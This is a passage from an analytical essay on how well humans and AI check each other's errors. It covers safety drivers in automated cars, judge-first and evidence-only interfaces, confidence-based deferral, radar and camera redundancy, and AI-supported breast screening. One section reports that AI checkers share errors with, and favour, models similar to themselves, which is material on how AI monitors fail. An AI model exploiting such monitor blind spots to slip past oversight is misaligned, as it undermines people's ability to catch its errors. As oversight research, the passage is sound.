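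After a takeover, the automated car hit the other vehicle in 14 of 45 rear-end crashes and sideswipes (31%), compared with about 2% when the automation was driving. It is more likely that safety drivers saw that the car was about to hit something and some took over too late than that they made things worse by intervening. But the data cannot separate these late rescues from crashes that the takeover caused, which can also happen. Before the Tempe crash, for example, one of Uber's operators had taken control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

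Evidence about supervised driving is also becoming scarcer. Cars without a safety driver accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025.

### Rescues that leave no crash report

An investigator who studied only crashes with a supervisor aboard would find that the supervisor had failed to prevent every one of them. This would be so even if supervisors had corrected 99% of the AI's dangerous errors, because successful rescues do not produce crashes:

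crashes = dangerous errors × (1 − rescue rate)

The operators' rescue rate can't be calculated from Avride's 16 crashes alone. The crash reports would be the same whether the cars had made 20 dangerous errors and the operators had corrected four, a rescue rate of 20%, or the cars had made 1,600 and the operators had corrected 1,584, a rate of 99%.

The rest of the joint-outcome table is just as hard to fill in, because there are no public records of most of what happens on the road.

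| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | A needless takeover, in a disengagement record | Ordinary driving, usually unrecorded |
| **AI wrong** | A rescue, in a disengagement record, or a crash if it comes too late | A crash report if there is a reportable collision; otherwise usually nothing |

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers the crashes. Companies keep disengagement records of when a person or the system switches the automation off, and these cover most of the interventions. Someone still has to work out which of the recorded takeovers were rescues.

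Uber's operators made an initial classification of takeovers while driving. After a takeover, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds. The operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if it had not, usually because the car had only behaved oddly. The operator had to decide quickly, just after taking control, and could not know what the car would have done next. Engineers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator to find out, but the answer depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

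The number of takeovers that prevented a crash can make a large difference to the supervisors' rescue rate. Suppose a fleet has had 16 crashes and 400 takeovers. If 64 of the takeovers prevented a crash, the supervisors rescued the car from 64 of 80 dangerous errors, or 80%. If 384 did, the rescue rate was 96%. The takeover rate alone, such as roughly one every 100 kilometres in Scania's Swedish trial, could reflect poor software, a cautious driver or both.

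Disengagement records are still useful to the companies that hold them. Avride reviewed its crashes, disengagements and near misses before it identified the fault behind its recall. Its report to NHTSA gives no count of disengagements or near misses, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its operators succeeded.

Even complete records of crashes and takeovers would not be enough to calculate the error correlation, φ. A supervisor who recognised an error but acted too late appears among the failures, so the records measure the rescue rate and understate the catch rate. Calculating φ also requires cases where the AI was right and the person would have been wrong. When a car brakes for a cyclist its supervisor had not noticed, the supervisor's error has no consequences and goes unrecorded. Crash reports are therefore compatible with human and AI errors being strongly correlated, independent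 or complementary.

Which operator lapses get recorded depends on who is looking for them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video from inside the cars to identify 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It could not document how many videos it had checked, and it usually checked only after somebody had reported a colleague. The NTSB found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed video of the operator in Tempe, who had completed the same route 73 times. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road without incident. Investigators know about that lapse only because the car crashed on the next lap.

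Companies also control much of the evidence about their own failures. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the dragging. The state's motor vehicle department said this was partly because Cruise had failed to disclose in a meeting that its car had driven on after the first impact. Cruise later published the reviews it had commissioned from a law firm and from Exponent. Koopman (2024) based his analysis of the crash largely on those two reviews, one of them redacted. In the school-bus query, NHTSA has marked Waymo's total incident count as confidential.

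## Which arrangements keep human and machine errors independent?

A person's errors can come to match an AI's in two ways. The person may see the AI's answer and follow it, or the two may start from the same evidence and find the same cases hard. Asking the person to judge first, or hiding the AI's answer, addresses only the first cause. Using different sensors or training data may reduce the second. Routing cases between people and AI aims to send people the cases where they are more likely to be right, but it doesn't make the errors more independent.

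### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer cannot have copied it. They can then compare the two and look again if they differ.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method and two others that make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered advice with an explanation, and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

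When the AI was wrong, people working without it identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people given immediate advice and 27% for people given advice with one of the three obstacles. The obstacles therefore recovered just under half of the correct answers lost to the advice. All three worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't support judging first over the other two. Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% with an obstacle and 56% without), which implies that the obstacles made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. People also found the designs with obstacles more complex, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

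*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) isolated the effect of judging first. Trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Yan randomly assigned them to answer before seeing an AI's recommendation, after seeing it, or without AI. When the recommendation was misleading, judging first raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.9. When it was good, judging first lowered the odds by 18%. That difference was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 13% higher, so judging first may make people less accurate when the advice is good. Half of the recommendations were misleading. With a more accurate AI, good advice would be far more common, so a small loss of accuracy on good advice could outweigh the gain on bad advice.

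Professionals who judge first may barely use the AI's answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% against 96%). Judging first took no extra time on average. But those who did so changed only about 5% of the provisional diagnoses that disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

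Other people move much further towards the AI's answer, even after judging the case themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's, whether or not this improved their answer, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first makes the first answer independent, but the final answer may still follow the AI's.

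An organisation can avoid this problem by using the first answer without asking for a revision. In Berger and colleagues' *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judged each case separately. If they agreed, their answer stood; otherwise, a second person decided. This procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets compared. The researchers attribute the advantage to people's limited ability to tell when the AI's advice is right.

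The procedure still depends on error correlation, because nobody reviews an error that the first person and the AI share. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong on 10% of items and the first person is wrong on 20%. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the second person is right on 80% of the disputed items.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Both wrong, so the error stands | 2.0% | 6.8% |
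| Disputed, so a second person decides | 26.0% | 16.4% |
| Final accuracy | 92.8% | 89.9% |

If errors are independent, the procedure improves on the AI's 90% accuracy, but with a φ of 0.4, the two people's work adds nothing to accuracy. The second person would probably find disputed items harder than average, which would lower accuracy in both cases. The procedure also doesn't suit driving, because a driver has no time to call for a second opinion.

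### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help people without telling them its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking raters to fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

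The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, these raters did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right 84–86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

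These figures imply that showing evidence raised the error correlation slightly, from a φ of about 0.10 to about 0.17, although raters caught no fewer of the assistant's errors. The correlation rose because raters improved mainly on the sentences the assistant had right. A higher φ therefore doesn't always mean that supervision has got worse, and it is safer to look at the catch rate as well.

In a later round, practised raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, with its verdict and confidence level, made them less accurate. Even without a verdict, the assistant selects what the rater reads, so if its search misses the one page that contradicts a sentence, the rater may miss it too.

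An account of what an AI did is also different from evidence about whether its answer is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an AI agent that completes tasks in a web browser. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

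Twelve people tested the new interface and found errors faster than with the old one. But their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a company that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new interface a success.

### Routing cases to whoever is likelier to be right

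People don't have to check every answer. In a method called learning to defer, engineers train an AI to decide whether to answer each case or hand it to a person. A simpler version hands a person every case in which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.

Jain and colleagues used the simpler version. They ran their fact-checking AI 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and the majority vote of several raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right more often (71.3% against 60.5%). Giving the raters those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when they also saw the AI's evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the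 gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

This kind of routing works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers call this metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*. They show that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The table applies their formula to two imaginary AIs, each paired with a person who is right 70% of the time. In the last row, the person is less accurate on the referred cases and the referral rule stays the same.

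| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 75% | 80% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 90% | 60% |
| Cases referred to the person | 31% | 6% |
| Share of the AI's errors referred | 78% | 9% |
| Accuracy of the pair | 85% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the person is right on only half of the referred cases | 79% | 79% |

A refers most of its errors to people, while B keeps nearly all of its own. The last row shows how error correlation can cancel this advantage, since referring A's low-confidence cases achieves much less if people also find them hard. Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour was most common among moving dots, with the help of an AI's answer and confidence. People did better when the AI's confidence more clearly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

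People make more mistakes when they receive too many referrals. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, derived a rule that accounts for this. For each possible workload, the system calculates the expected loss from deciding each case itself, subtracts the expected loss from asking a person with that workload, and selects the cases with the largest differences for referral. It then compares the workloads and chooses the one with the lowest total loss.

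Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 8, a miss 12 and each referral to an operator 0.5. If the system estimates a 40% chance that an object on a radar screen is hostile, the expected penalty for deciding alone is 4.8. Referral would reduce the total to 1.46 if a lightly loaded operator makes either mistake 10% of the time, but only to 3.38 if an overloaded operator errs 30% of the time. In a radar simulator test, the referral rule did significantly better than one that ignored the system's observations of each object.

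Kaza and colleagues assume that, given an object's true state, the operator's evidence is independent of the system's. If the same objects are hard for both, the rule will overestimate how much the operator can help and may refer too many cases.

None of these methods catches confident errors. If the radar system puts the chance that an object is hostile at 1%, its expected loss is only 0.12 if it decides by itself and about 1.30 if it asks the lightly loaded operator, so it decides by itself. This is correct if the 1% is accurate, but for a new type of aircraft that figure may have no basis, and nothing in the calculation would reveal this. For the same reason, the classifier that labels a fallen sofa a lorry with 95% confidence would not refer the case to a person. A program that learns from past cases when to defer has the same weakness, because a novel input resembles none of them.

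Even on ordinary inputs, AI makes many of its errors with high confidence. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other errors, about 125, never reached a person, so even perfect raters could not have raised overall accuracy above 93.5% at that threshold.

Shi and colleagues tried routing rules, which also gained nothing on average, and they recommend testing new kinds of assistance specifically on answers that are confidently wrong. A separate novelty detector could refer some of these cases to a person, but it would also raise many false alarms. An organisation can also have people review a random sample of the confident answers to estimate how often they are wrong, but a 2% sample would catch only about 2% of the errors.

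### A second AI as the checker

A second AI is cheap, doesn't get tired and can react fast enough to check the driving of a moving car. But it is less useful the more errors it shares with the first, and language models seem to share more errors as they improve.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 language models to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Their measure adapts error consistency, κ, to count two models as similar only if they tend to choose the same wrong answers, and to account for the probability each model assigned to each answer. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis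 suggested that switching architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A checker that shares a model's mistaken beliefs will tend to accept answers based on them.

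These were all language models, and newer ones have since surpassed them, so the trend may not hold for camera systems or the latest models. But in the image experiments described earlier, networks also agreed with each other more than with people.

A checker whose errors are highly correlated with those of the AI it checks can still be useful if it is accurate enough. Suppose the first AI is wrong on 10% of items. A second AI with the same error rate and a φ of 0.6, the correlation that Shi's group found between Sonnet and Gemini, would be right on 36% of the items the first gets wrong. A person who is wrong on 20% of items, with a φ of 0.41, would be right on only 31% of them. People were the better check in Shi's study because they were almost as accurate as the models. On tasks where AI is now much more accurate than people, a second AI may catch more errors despite the higher correlation,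 but the errors that both AIs share will then matter most.

### Different sensors and training data

Darkness, glare and fog can impair both a driver's eyes and a camera. Radar and lidar send out their own signals, so they can detect an obstacle in the dark, and radar also works well in fog. In signal detection theory, using a different sensor lowers the correlation between the noise in two observers' evidence.

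How much this helps depends on how the car combines the reports. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 5% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, and that their errors are independent.

| | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 1% |
| Brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 2% |
| Brakes only if both do | 9.75% | 0.01% |

The second rule prevents most misses but doubles the false alarms and the cost of buying and maintaining sensors. Under the third, the extra sensor does not reduce misses. Independent sensors can also feed the same faulty software. In the Tempe crash, radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian, but the software did not predict her path in time.

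The 2021 image experiments showed that training data can matter more than design, so an engineer who wants an independent checker should probably start with different data. This may be difficult with language models, since their developers draw on much of the same public text. The checker could also be less accurate if the second dataset is smaller or worse.

A supervisor can also have evidence that the AI lacks, such as a patient's history or a police officer's instructions at the roadside. Engineers could give the AI the same information, which would probably make it more accurate. But the supervisor would then add less, because the two would share more of their evidence.

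### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Breast screening has produced some of the best field evidence on human–AI teams. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*

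Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that the AI arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% (ecancer, 2026). This is strong evidence, of a kind laboratory studies cannot provide, that the whole arrangement works better than standard screening in that population.

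The number of cancers that appeared between screenings fell by 12%, which was not statistically significant. If the two groups were equally large, this result and the detection rates together imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Some of these extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm, so the AI did not prevent a dangerous miss in every case.

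The trial's results are also not enough to calculate the error correlation. Suppose that a cancer goes undetected only if both the radiologist and the program miss it. If each misses 30% of cancers and φ is 0.5, they jointly miss 19.5%, as in the trial. They would also jointly miss 19.5% if the radiologist missed 35%, the program missed 50% and φ were only 0.08. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need the program's answer and the radiologist's unaided answer for the same mammograms. The sorting by risk may also have helped in another way, since readers tend to miss fewer cancers when they expect cancer more often.

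A smaller experiment shows that even experts can lose much of their independence when they see such a program's suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The suggestions were wrong far more often than anyone would accept from a real program, so these figures do not predict what happens in a clinic.

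The trial's averages are also weak evidence about unfamiliar cases, which were probably too rare to affect them. If a tumour looked unlike anything in the program's training data, the program might give the mammogram a low risk score and leave the suspicious area unmarked. Only one radiologist would then read the mammogram, instead of the two in standard screening.
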